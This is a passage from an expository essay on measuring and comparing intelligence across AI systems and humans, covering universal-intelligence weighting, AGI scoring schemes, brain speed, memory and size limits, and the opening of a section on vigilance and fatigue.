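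But K is an exponent in the formula for universal intelligence, so 100 extra bits divide an environment's weight by 2^100. Even a few bits can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are only two environments, A and B, and describing A takes 2 bits on one machine while describing B takes 5. An agent that earns 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B scores 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.2, or about 0.23. An agent that earns 0.2 in A and 0.9 in B scores about 0.08. On a machine where A takes 5 bits and B takes 2, the two agents' scores are swapped.

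Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how extreme this effect can be. They constructed reference machines that give a large share of the weight to an environment where any departure from a chosen strategy ends reward forever. If that strategy is to do nothing, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

The same method can make AIXI look stupid. Once AIXI's first action is known, 99 per cent of the weight can be given to an environment where that action leads to no reward and any other first action leads to full reward. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

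Prediction is less sensitive to the choice of machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when an ideal predictor guesses a computable sequence of digits, changing the machine adds only a fixed number of errors. The predictor sees the correct digit after every guess, so it can recover from bad initial assumptions, whereas an agent that avoids an action because it expects disaster may never discover that the action was safe.

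Leike and Hutter regard their machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One idea is to require a short program that translates between the chosen machine and an ordinary computer. Requiring this in only one direction is not enough, because a machine that favours an arbitrary strategy can run the ordinary computer's programs with as few as 10 extra bits. The requirement also leaves open which computer counts as ordinary.

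These results show that universal intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine, even though one of its inventors hoped to avoid human bias by defining it through computation. They don't show that switching between familiar programming languages would change how ordinary agents rank. A learning program might score higher than a random one whichever of those languages is used.

### The appeal to Occam's razor

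In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but they reject using Occam's razor to weight the environments. They argue that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently. They also know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real.

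Machine learning researchers have good reasons to prefer simple models, which take less computing power and often make better predictions about new data. But Dominitz and Manski note that these reasons are practical and hold even if the truth is not simple.

Surveys show the danger of choosing a hypothesis because it is simple. Suppose 60 per cent of people answer a survey and half of those who answer support a policy. The simplest hypothesis is that the people who didn't answer have the same views, which puts support at 50 per cent. But true support is 30 per cent if none of them support the policy and 70 per cent if all of them do. A larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow this range. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) examines whether choosing one hypothesis for its simplicity leads to good decisions at all. A government could instead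 look for a policy that works acceptably at any level of support between 30 and 70 per cent.

A measure that covers infinitely many environments must favor simple ones to some degree. The environments can't all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. There are only finitely many programs of any given length, so a finite total requires very complex environments to have very small weights. But this does not explain why the weight should halve with each extra bit of program length, or which environments should count as simple. Dominitz and Manski's criticism therefore applies to the weights Legg and Hutter chose, which determine the ranking.

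### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

With a finite set of problems, equal weights are possible, but they can make every rule for guessing score the same. Suppose someone has written down three digits, each 0 or 1, and you see the first two and have to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences, and each counts equally. If you see 1, 1 and guess 1, you are right for the sequence 111 and wrong for 110. The same happens after every other pair, so any rule is right for four of the eight sequences, whether it always continues a pattern or always breaks it.

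This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorems, which the mathematician David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. No learning method is better than any other at predicting cases it hasn't seen when performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight.

Some critics have concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight all environments equally. In the example with digits, suppose 000 and 111 each have a probability of 1/4 and the other six sequences each have a probability of 1/12. Guessing that the second digit will match the first is then right two-thirds of the time, while guessing that it will differ is right one-third of the time.

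The theorem shows that no method is better regardless of which problems come up. It therefore doesn't show that all minds are equally capable in our world, where some regularities are far more common than others. A machine could still be better than people at every task people care about, because those tasks are a tiny and highly structured part of all possible problems. Legg and Hutter leave open whether a different theorem of this kind might limit computable agents on their own measure.

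### General or universal

The no-free-lunch theorem also came up in a public argument between two prominent AI researchers in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. In his view, we are good at dealing with the physical world and each other, and we seem general to ourselves because we can't imagine most of the problems we can't solve.

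Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some degree, but he considered the brain extremely general because its basic design could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. As evidence, he noted that people had invented chess, modern science and passenger jets with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

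LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, but he offered a calculation too. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, a visual task is a rule that assigns yes or no to every possible pattern of signals. Three fibres would allow 8 patterns and 2^8, or 256, rules. A million fibres allow 2^(2^1,000,000) rules. If the brain has 10^14 connections and each takes 32 bits to describe, it can be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) states. The brain can therefore implement only a tiny fraction of the possible rules.

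The calculation is correct, but it sets a standard that no machine could meet either. Almost all of those rules are random lists of answers, with no pattern that would allow a shorter description. Even a computer the size of the Earth could store only a tiny fraction of them. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, LeCun's calculation counts every possible problem equally, including those that nobody will ever face. It shows that people aren't universal problem solvers, but Hassabis had not claimed they were.

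LeCun has a stronger case when he objects to treating "general" as a synonym for "human-level", as *The Relativity of AGI* also does. In 2026 Judah Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues proposed replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also fill gaps where people have no ability. This definition focuses on the ability to learn new skills rather than on a fixed set of skills. But it still uses people as the reference, and someone has to decide which tasks are important.

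### Why any weighting is arbitrary

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no one can calculate a general intelligence score objectively. Researchers would have to list every type of task, decide how much each matters, measure performance on all of them and combine the results. If one reasonable method gave a system a score of 3.56, another equally reasonable method would give it a very different score.

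Even the list of tasks is arbitrary. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes an enormous amount of processing, but it is unclear whether this uses the same ability as solving word puzzles. A score that excludes vision leaves out a large part of what human brains do, and one that includes it must be based on some choice of how much weight to give vision relative to reasoning. Tasks chosen by people also tend to suit people. We can't detect electric fields in water, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea, so a test based on what dolphins do could make us look very limited.

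Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that intelligence is "massively multidimensional" and call the intelligence of AI systems "strange" because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unfamiliar. An image recognition program might identify thousands of objects correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They argue that such a mistake does not disprove the program's general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not disprove ours.

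Their view also changes what AI progress could look like. On a single scale, a machine that starts below human level must pass through it to get above it. If there is no single scale, a machine might overtake people at one task after another without ever having a mix of abilities like a person's.

The argument shows that no total is uniquely correct, but a total can still be useful. Statistics offices measure inflation by weighting prices according to what households buy. A household that spends half its income on rent experiences a different rate, but the official figure still helps with wage negotiations. An employer could similarly weight a machine's abilities by how often a job requires them. The result would measure the machine's value for that job rather than its general intelligence.

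Some comparisons also give the same result under almost every weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs have narrower abilities than people by almost any plausible standard. The arbitrariness of a weighting therefore matters only to the extent that reasonable weightings disagree.

### An AGI score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, divides cognition into ten abilities, based on the CHC theory of human abilities, and gives each a weight of 10 per cent in a single score. A system gets 100 per cent if it can do everything on a long list of tasks that well-educated adults can typically do. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent.

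| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) points out that giving all ten abilities equal weight amounts to a strong claim that they matter equally, even though it may look neutral. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, while one that can't retain anything new lacks something essential.

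Reynolds bases his alternative weights mainly on how strongly each ability correlates with the general factor in people. In his illustrative version, reasoning counts for 14 per cent, mathematics for 13 per cent and speed for 6 per cent. These weights would raise GPT-5's total from 57 to about 64 per cent, which is odd given his argument about memory. Long-term storage, where GPT-5 scored zero, gets a weight of only 7 per cent, so the zero lowers the total less than before. An essential ability can correlate weakly with the general factor because the factor reflects only differences between people. Reynolds accepts that such correlations are a poor substitute for experiments on what happens when an ability fails.

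The score also depends on how the list divides up abilities. CHC theory has often treated the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one broad ability. If the two are combined, GPT-5 gets 20 per cent for that ability, and its average across the resulting nine abilities is 61 per cent, four points higher for the same performance.

A further problem is that an average can hide severe weaknesses. Take two systems with two abilities each. The first scores 90 and 0, and the second scores 40 and 40. Their arithmetic means are

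(90 + 0) / 2 = 45 and (40 + 40) / 2 = 40

so the first system is ahead. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the square root (or the tenth root, for ten abilities):

√(90 × 0) = 0 and √(40 × 40) = 40

Now the second system is ahead. Both means are valid, but they suit different tasks. The arithmetic mean suits tasks where strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, such as a quiz with separate rounds on history and sport. The geometric mean suits tasks that need every ability at once, such as surgery, where perfect knowledge is no use without control of the hands.

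Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a formula that includes both:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The s values are the scores for the n abilities, and p controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean. Below 0, the weakest ability has even more influence. In the example above, the ranking switches at p = 0.85, so a slight penalty for imbalance is enough to put the second system ahead.

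Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 per cent (his figure for the arithmetic mean) to 24 per cent, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7 per cent. He argues that the lower figures are more realistic because GPT-5 scored only 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version. This is weak support, since 20 per cent on one test doesn't represent the same ability as 20 per cent on another.

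The stricter scores also depend on how Fourati treats zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero. He avoids this by replacing each zero with a millionth of the full score, which gives 16 per cent. If he had used a hundredth instead, which no memory test could distinguish from a millionth, the result would have been about 39 per cent.

Fourati's criticism mainly concerns how to interpret scores between the extremes, such as 57 per cent. Each ability in *A Definition of AGI* has a maximum of 10 points, so mathematical skill beyond that maximum can't compensate for missing memory. A system gets 100 per cent only with full marks for all ten abilities, whichever mean is used. But if GPT-5's score for long-term storage rose from zero to 30 per cent, the arithmetic mean would rise by only three percentage points, while Fourati's geometric mean would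 rise from 16 to about 55 per cent.

### When one index works well

The case for a single index is strongest when abilities rise and fall together. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses this approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It gives each model one capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then looks for the values that best match the published results. In simplified form,

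expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

where e is about 2.72. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, a model two units above that difficulty should score 88 per cent, and one two units below it 12 per cent. Because the same capability value has to account for all of a model's results, Epoch can compare an old model with a new one even if they took mostly different tests.

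The more strongly tests correlate, the less the choice of weights matters. In Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 language models, 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73. Suppose every pair correlated at exactly that level, and two researchers each built an index from six of the tests, with none in common. Their indices would correlate at 0.94 and rank the models almost identically. If every pair of tests correlated at only 0.1, the two indices would correlate at 0.40.

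The index would also help predict results on new tasks. The average of all 12 tests would correlate at 0.84 with a thirteenth test that was related to them in the same way. If the tests correlated with each other at 0.1, this would fall to 0.24. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that reducing intelligence to one number loses a great deal of information if its dimensions correlate weakly. The loss is much smaller when the correlations are strong.

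An index like Epoch's is therefore a reasonable way to follow the progress of language models. It is less reliable for choosing between two leading models of the same generation, which may differ mainly in their strengths. It also does not provide a scale for comparing models with people, because the correlations it depends on might not hold in a group that includes both.

### "Smarter than humans" without a scale

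Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He noted, for example, that squirrels can remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do.

Kelly's premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. There is no single correct measure of the size of a box, since one could use its volume, its surface area or its longest side. Yet a box that is longer, wider and taller than another is bigger on all three measures. Similarly, suppose a machine scores a₁, a₂, …, aₙ on n abilities and a person scores b₁, b₂, …, bₙ. If every a is larger than the corresponding b, then

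w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ > w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

for any weights w that are not negative and not all zero. The machine also has the higher geometric mean. To establish this kind of superiority, nobody has to decide how much mathematics is worth compared with memory, or whether equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability. It is enough to know who is better at each ability.

Decision theorists use the same idea for choices under uncertainty. Dominitz and Manski explain that one action dominates another if it turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Nearly everyone agrees that people should reject dominated actions, but there is no agreed method for choosing among the rest.

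GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities and the same on the other three. Different weights and types of average change the size of its lead, but no set of weights puts GPT-4 ahead. We can therefore meaningfully say that GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4 at these ten abilities, even if intelligence has no single scale.

One agent can be superior to another on every dimension only if the list of dimensions is limited. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can dominate another across all computable environments. For any two agents that sometimes act differently, there is an environment that leads them to a point where they differ, then rewards the first agent's choice forever and gives nothing for any other choice. A second environment rewards the second agent's choice instead. But such environments have little to do with intelligence in the ordinary sense, and nobody would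 call a machine less capable than a person for scoring lower in one of them.

Dominance also becomes rarer as the list of abilities gets longer. If two systems are compared on three unrelated abilities, with no ties, the chance that one is better at all three is 1 in 4. With ten unrelated abilities, the chance is 1 in 512. Splitting broad abilities into narrow ones can reveal exceptions. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and 7 out of 10 for reasoning, but within reasoning it scored zero for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback.

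On the evidence in *A Definition of AGI*, neither people nor GPT-5 were better at everything. A well-educated adult could form lasting new memories, which GPT-5 could not, but GPT-5 was far better at some specific tasks. Any claim that one was smarter overall would have depended on how much weight each ability was given, so Kelly's objection is fair for comparisons like this one.

A machine could also come close to dominating people, with only a few weaknesses. Suppose it is 10 points better than people at 99 abilities and 50 points worse at one. People would have the higher weighted average only if that one ability got more than a sixth of the total weight. Long-term memory might deserve that much, but whistling would not. "Smarter than humans" would then be true under nearly all sensible weightings, which is about as much precision as we expect when we call one person a better cook than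 another. Definitions of superintelligence that require a system to exceed people at "virtually all" cognitive tasks have a similar meaning and don't need a single scale.

Kelly also argued that machines are unlikely to reach this point because every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't match specialised minds at each thing they do. He may be right that a general system will always lose to some specialised machine, as language models have lost to dedicated chess programs. But to be smarter than humans, a machine only has to outperform humans. It could also use the specialised programs as tools, as a person uses a calculator.

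## The brain's limits of speed, memory and size

Human brains are slow, can hold only a few things in mind at once and have to fit inside a skull. Scientists can measure these limits in physical units, such as metres per second or cubic centimetres, so comparing a brain with a computer on any one of them is easier than comparing their intelligence. It is harder to say how much a physical advantage improves thinking.

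### How fast neurons work

A neuron signals by sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre called an axon. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate in fibroblasts* puts the typical rate in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at a few spikes a second. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) cites an estimate that the average cortical axon can sustain only about 7 spikes a second. An ordinary laptop processor runs through about 3 billion cycles a second.

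Spikes also travel slowly. Their speed depends on the axon's thickness and whether it is coated in myelin, a fatty insulator. Liewald, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, measured myelinated axons from three human brains and found diameters from 0.16 to 9 thousandths of a millimetre, mostly below 1. The thickest probably carry spikes at about 30 metres a second, so a spike would take 5 milliseconds to cover the 15 centimetres between distant parts of the cortex. Axons without myelin conduct at less than 1 metre a second, so the same journey would take more than 150 milliseconds. Electrical signals in a cable travel at over 100 million metres a second.

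Thicker axons would speed up the brain but take up more room. Liewald and colleagues cite a calculation that human brains would have to be impossibly large for their signals to arrive as quickly as they do in small brains. They also suggest that slow axons may be useful, because a neuron that receives signals after different delays can respond to a pattern that unfolds over time. This may help people tell apart speech sounds such as "b" and "p".

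Comparing a spike with a processor cycle exaggerates the computer's speed advantage, because one cycle does very little and the brain has about 90 billion neurons working at the same time. Neurons' slowness matters more when each step depends on the one before. If a neuron needs about 5 milliseconds to respond to its inputs, a person who recognises a face in half a second has time for only about 100 steps in a row. The brain must therefore do much of the work in parallel.

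### Ten bits a second

The speed of human behaviour is easier to interpret than the speed of single neurons. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people process about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Typing shows how the calculation works. An expert typist manages about 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is

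120 × 5 / 60 = 10 characters a second

English is predictable, and a reader who has seen "th" will often guess that "e" comes next. Each character therefore carries less information than the log₂ 27, or about 4.8, bits it would carry if the 26 letters and the space were equally likely. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess the next letter in a text and estimated from their success that each character carries about 1 bit. At that rate, the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Speaking, reading, memorising digits and solving Rubik's Cube give similar rates.

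The senses take in far more information than the typist produces. According to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory*, each of the 6 million cones in one eye, the cells that detect colour, transmits about 270 bits a second. Together they transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, more than 100 million times the typist's output.

The figure of 10 bits a second counts only choices that affect the outcome of the task, so it leaves out most of what the typist's body does. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that pressing a key harder or blinking between keystrokes doesn't change the text, so neither counts. The work of guiding each finger to its key doesn't count either. The figure also leaves out knowledge that people already share, which lets a short sentence convey a great deal.

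The gap between 10 bits a second and a billion therefore comes partly from counting in two different ways. The billion adds up the output of every cone, even though neighbouring cones usually receive similar light, whereas the typing figure excludes everything predictable. Estimates for speech also depend on what is counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites 39 bits a second for the sounds and 13 for the words. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* compares the human rate with the 8 million bits a second of a high-quality YouTube stream, but most of those bits describe pixels, and a transcript of the same video would need very few.

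Other methods also give rates in the tens of bits a second. In an experiment in *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019), people responded to a sequence of stimuli, and each additional bit of surprise slowed their responses by 32 milliseconds. That implies about 31 bits a second, not counting the fixed time it takes to see something and press a key. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues, 2021) gives 10 to 50 bits a second for conscious processing. None of these methods can rule out a faster stream of thoughts that never affects behaviour, and Jiang leaves open whether one exists.

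A language model can work much faster than a person. At 100 tokens a second and about four characters per token, it writes about 400 characters a second. At 1 bit per character, that equals the output of 40 expert typists. Models read even faster than they write, and Genewein and colleagues note that current models can take in several books in seconds. These rates don't measure the quality of the work.

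### Seven items, or four

Working memory holds what a person is using at the moment, such as a phone number between reading it and dialling it. In 1956 the American psychologist George Miller observed in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* that most people can repeat a list of about seven items. The limit applies to items rather than bits. People can repeat about nine binary digits (zeros and ones), which carry 9 bits, or about five short words. If the words come from a list of 1,000, each carries about 10 bits, so the five words carry about 50.

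Miller called these items chunks, meaning groups of elements that a person remembers as one thing. For example, someone who knows binary numbers can divide 101000100111 into groups of three, read them as 5, 0, 4 and 7, and remember four digits instead of twelve.

Nelson Cowan, another American psychologist, argued in 2001 that the true limit is about four chunks. People can often remember seven items because they group them or silently repeat them. They do worse when an experiment prevents both, for instance by showing coloured squares for a fraction of a second. Other researchers doubt that memory holds a fixed number of items. They think people divide a limited resource among all the items, so each memory becomes less precise as the number of items grows.

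In the late 1970s the psychologists Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon tested whether training could raise the limit. A student with an ordinary memory practised repeating random digits, which he heard at one a second. After about 230 hours over 20 months, his span had risen from 7 digits to almost 80. He was a keen runner and remembered many groups of digits as race times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. If a group couldn't be a time, he might treat it as an age or a date. He then arranged the groups into larger groups.

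When the researchers gave him letters instead of digits, his span fell back to about six, so his working memory had not become ten times larger. He had learned to store digits quickly in long-term memory and find them again. He also stayed well within 10 bits a second, since a random digit carries only 3.3 bits.

A language model's context can hold a million tokens word for word, but a token is a very different unit from a chunk. To a chess master, a chunk can be a familiar arrangement of several pieces, so four chunks can describe much of a board. A model also may not use everything in a large context well, and its performance often drops as the context fills up.

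### The best size for a brain

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses nearly 20 per cent of its oxygen, as Szegedi, Douida and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*. Hofman puts its power use at about 15 watts. That is far less than a single processor of the kind that runs large language models, which can draw 700 watts or more.

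A larger brain would have more neurons but also need more wiring. If each of U units sent a connection to every other unit, there would be U(U − 1) connections, which is 90 for 10 units and 9,900 for 100. Real brains save wiring by connecting mostly nearby neurons. Even so, as brains get larger, white matter, which contains the long-distance axons, grows faster than grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and local connections.

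Hofman measured this across monkeys, apes and humans. Grey matter grows with brain volume V to the power 0.985 and white matter to the power 1.241. If the volume doubles, grey matter increases by a factor of 1.98 and white matter by 2.36. The space left for everything outside the cortex and its wiring, including the cerebellum and brain stem, is approximately

V − 0.503 V^0.985 − 0.063 V^1.241

The constants 0.503 and 0.063 follow from the maximum that Hofman reports for this space. The formula gives these volumes in cubic centimetres:

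| Whole brain | Grey matter | White matter | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (modern human) | 632 | 505 | 263 |
| 3,575 | 1,591 | 1,618 | 366 |
| 8,750 | 3,840 | 4,910 | 0 |

The last column peaks at a brain size of 3,575 cubic centimetres, about two and a half times the human size. At around 8,750 cubic centimetres, cortex and its wiring would fill the whole brain. Hofman takes the peak as the point of maximum processing power, because a larger brain would be less able to integrate the activity of its neurons. He places modern humans at about two thirds of that maximum.

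But the "two thirds" is a ratio of tissue volumes, and nobody has shown that thinking ability varies with the volume of tissue outside the cortex. The model also extrapolates far beyond any living primate. Hofman gives the steeper exponent a margin of 0.020 either way. Changing the exponent by that much, while keeping today's human brain fixed in the formula, moves the best volume to about 3,100 or 4,200 cubic centimetres.

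Hofman also assumes that a larger brain would have the same layout as existing primate brains, though he accepts that new structures or more specialised areas could evolve. Brains with other designs can be larger, and elephants' brains are well above his optimum size for primates. But size alone doesn't make elephants more intelligent than us, and Szegedi and colleagues note that they have fewer neurons in the cortex than the 16 billion in ours.

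Hofman cites two other models with similar results. One, based on how the cortex folds, gives a best size of 2,800 cubic centimetres. In the other, based on the speed of signals and the number of connections, the human brain is 20 to 30 per cent below the best possible performance, which a brain of about twice the volume would reach. On these estimates, a larger brain would perform only modestly better. Heat and energy supply would probably not stop the brain's growth until it was at least ten times its present size.

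Computers don't have to fit inside a skull, and a data centre can fill several buildings. But computers share the brain's wiring problem to some extent, because moving data between distant chips takes time and energy. Engineers therefore also keep the distance short between parts that communicate often.

### Why evolution stopped here

Evolution could have changed more than the brain's size. In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argue that improving one ability often makes something else worse. Drugs that sharpen attention, for example, can help people who find it hard to concentrate but impair those who already concentrate well. A very good memory has disadvantages too. Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian man who could remember long lists for years, had trouble recognising faces because he noticed every change of expression.

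A mother's pelvis also limits the size of a baby's head at birth. Hofman doubts that this prevents larger adult brains, because much of the human brain's growth already happens after birth.

Such trade-offs explain why people might not get smarter through natural selection, but they don't show that greater intelligence is impossible. Evolution favours traits that help an animal leave descendants. A mutation that made people better at mathematics but required much more food could have died out among hunter-gatherers, even though most people today could easily afford the food.

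Machines avoid the problems that come from biology, such as a difficult birth, but not those that come from learning. A program that memorises its training examples too closely may fail on new ones, much as Shereshevsky failed to recognise a familiar face. Any learner with limited time also has to choose between trying something new and using what already works.

### What digital systems can do that brains cannot

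Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems, and say that today's models already read fast and memorise on a large scale. Ordinary engineering practice shows that much of the rest is real too, although some of it has yet to be achieved.

| Advantage | Already observed | Still a prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output | models read several books in seconds | equally fast action in the physical world |
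| Faster internal processing | more or better chips speed up a model's reasoning | much larger gains from future hardware |
| Larger working memory and memorisation | models hold long documents and have memorised much of the internet | far larger capacities |
| Moving between computers | the same model runs on different machines | moving parts of a system while it works |
| Exact copying | companies run many copies of one model, and can save and restore its state | societies of copies that start, stop and resume as needed |
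| Shared learning | processors combine what they learn while training one model | large collectives that continuously share what each member learns at work |

The largest difference between AI models and people may be that models can be copied. Training a surgeon takes years, and the next surgeon has to start again, whereas a company that has trained one model can run thousands of copies. But the copies tend to make the same mistakes, so asking a thousand of them the same question is less useful than asking a thousand independent experts.

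Copies and faster chips also help less when part of a job can't go any faster. Suppose a tenth of a research project consists of waiting for cells to grow, and a machine does the rest 1,000 times as fast as people. The whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,000) = 9.9

Even infinitely fast thinking would raise this only to 10. Faster thinking therefore helps most in fields such as mathematics and programming, where little has to happen in the physical world.

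### How far people can stretch their limits

People have long found ways around their limits. Few can multiply 4,768 by 9,357 in their heads, but anyone who has learned long multiplication can do it on paper, because the paper holds the intermediate results. Training can also help people get around a limit for one kind of material, as it did for the student with the digits. Average IQ test scores also rose for most of the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), with no sign that the brain's design had changed.

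Organisations go further by dividing a problem among many people. No engineer understands every part of a passenger jet, yet a company can build one. But employees have to talk to each other, and a group of 100 has 4,950 possible pairs of people. Companies deal with this much as brains do, by dividing into departments that communicate mostly within themselves.

Some technology companies hope to remove the bottleneck with brain-computer interfaces, which read neural activity through electrodes. According to Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*, Zheng and Meister's work suggests that people would still communicate through them at about 10 bits a second. Jiang is less pessimistic. An interface could bypass injured or slow muscles, and software could predict the user's next words. But the user would still have to decide what to say and check the computer's output, so the amount of speech would not increase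 in proportion to the number of electrodes.

Whether human limits are fixed therefore depends on what we count as part of the person. The brain itself has changed little in thousands of years, but a person with a library, a computer and colleagues can do far more than before. People may still not keep up with machines, which can use the same libraries and computers.

### Limits that shape intelligence

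In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that the limits that hinder human thinking also explain why human intelligence has the form it does. He identifies three: limited time to learn, limited computing capacity and limited means of communication.

The first means that people have to learn from little data. A human life lasts less than a million hours. Someone who spent all of them listening to speech at 150 words a minute would hear fewer than 9 billion words, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on more than 400 billion tokens. Our ancestors could not wait for thousands of examples before learning to recognise a tiger. They needed inductive biases, which are the influences on a learner's conclusions other than the data. Evolution supplied some of these. Machine learning engineers can often collect more data instead.

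Limited computing capacity forces people to decide what is worth thinking about. Griffiths describes the ideal choice with a theory called rational metareasoning, in which a thinker tries to maximise

expected value of the best action found − cost of the thinking

Suppose a chess player has found a move that gives a 60 per cent chance of winning. Another minute of thought would raise this to 62 per cent, but having a minute less later in the game would lower it by 3 percentage points, so the player should move now. A program that does the same thinking in a tenth of the time would lose only 0.3 points and should keep thinking.

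People also save effort by dividing problems into smaller goals. A computer search has shown that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's Cube from any position, but the shortest solutions follow no pattern that a person could easily learn. The fastest human solvers work in stages, such as completing one side first, using methods that fit in a short booklet but take about 50 moves.

The third limit is that people can't copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths sees language and teaching partly as ways around this, along with writing and institutions such as scientific journals, which let knowledge accumulate over generations. Machines that can copy what they have learned may not need any of these. Genewein and colleagues discuss a related argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that slow communication forces people to form compact, abstract ideas about the world. A machine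 that can exchange huge amounts of raw data might form very different abstractions, or fewer of them.

If Griffiths is right, a mind without the human limits would differ from a human mind in more than speed. It might solve problems without recognisable stages and have no use for teaching. Go experts have already described some of the moves of Go programs as alien because they could see no particular goal behind them.

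Language models are a partial exception. They train on far more text than anyone could read, yet they divide problems into steps and explain their reasoning in ordinary language. They may have learned to do this from the human writing they trained on. Machines also have limits. No computer can calculate every possible game of chess to the end, so working toward smaller goals can reduce the computation they need too.

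Griffiths expects some machines to face nearly the same problems as people. A probe exploring a distant planet, for example, would have little power and a slow radio link to Earth, and it would have to act before instructions could arrive. It might need to learn quickly from a few examples and plan carefully, for much the same reasons people do.

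## Fatigue and performance over long tasks

People get worse at many tasks the longer they work. AI systems also fail more often at long tasks than at short ones, even though a program can run the same way in its ninth hour as in its first. Whether these failures resemble human tiredness depends on what causes them and what causes fatigue in people.

### Watching a clock for two hours

In 1943 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why air force radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. He built a plain clock face with a pointer that moved one step a second. Occasionally the pointer jumped two steps, and the person watching had to press a key. In his results, published in 1948, people missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26 to 28 per cent in each of the next three. Psychologists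 call this decline the vigilance decrement. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people made mistakes.

Mackworth found that urging people to pay attention had no effect. But a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or eliminate the decline in vigilance, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025).

People may miss more signals because they have become worse at telling signals from other events, or because they want more evidence before they press the key. Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms. It measures sensitivity as

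d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

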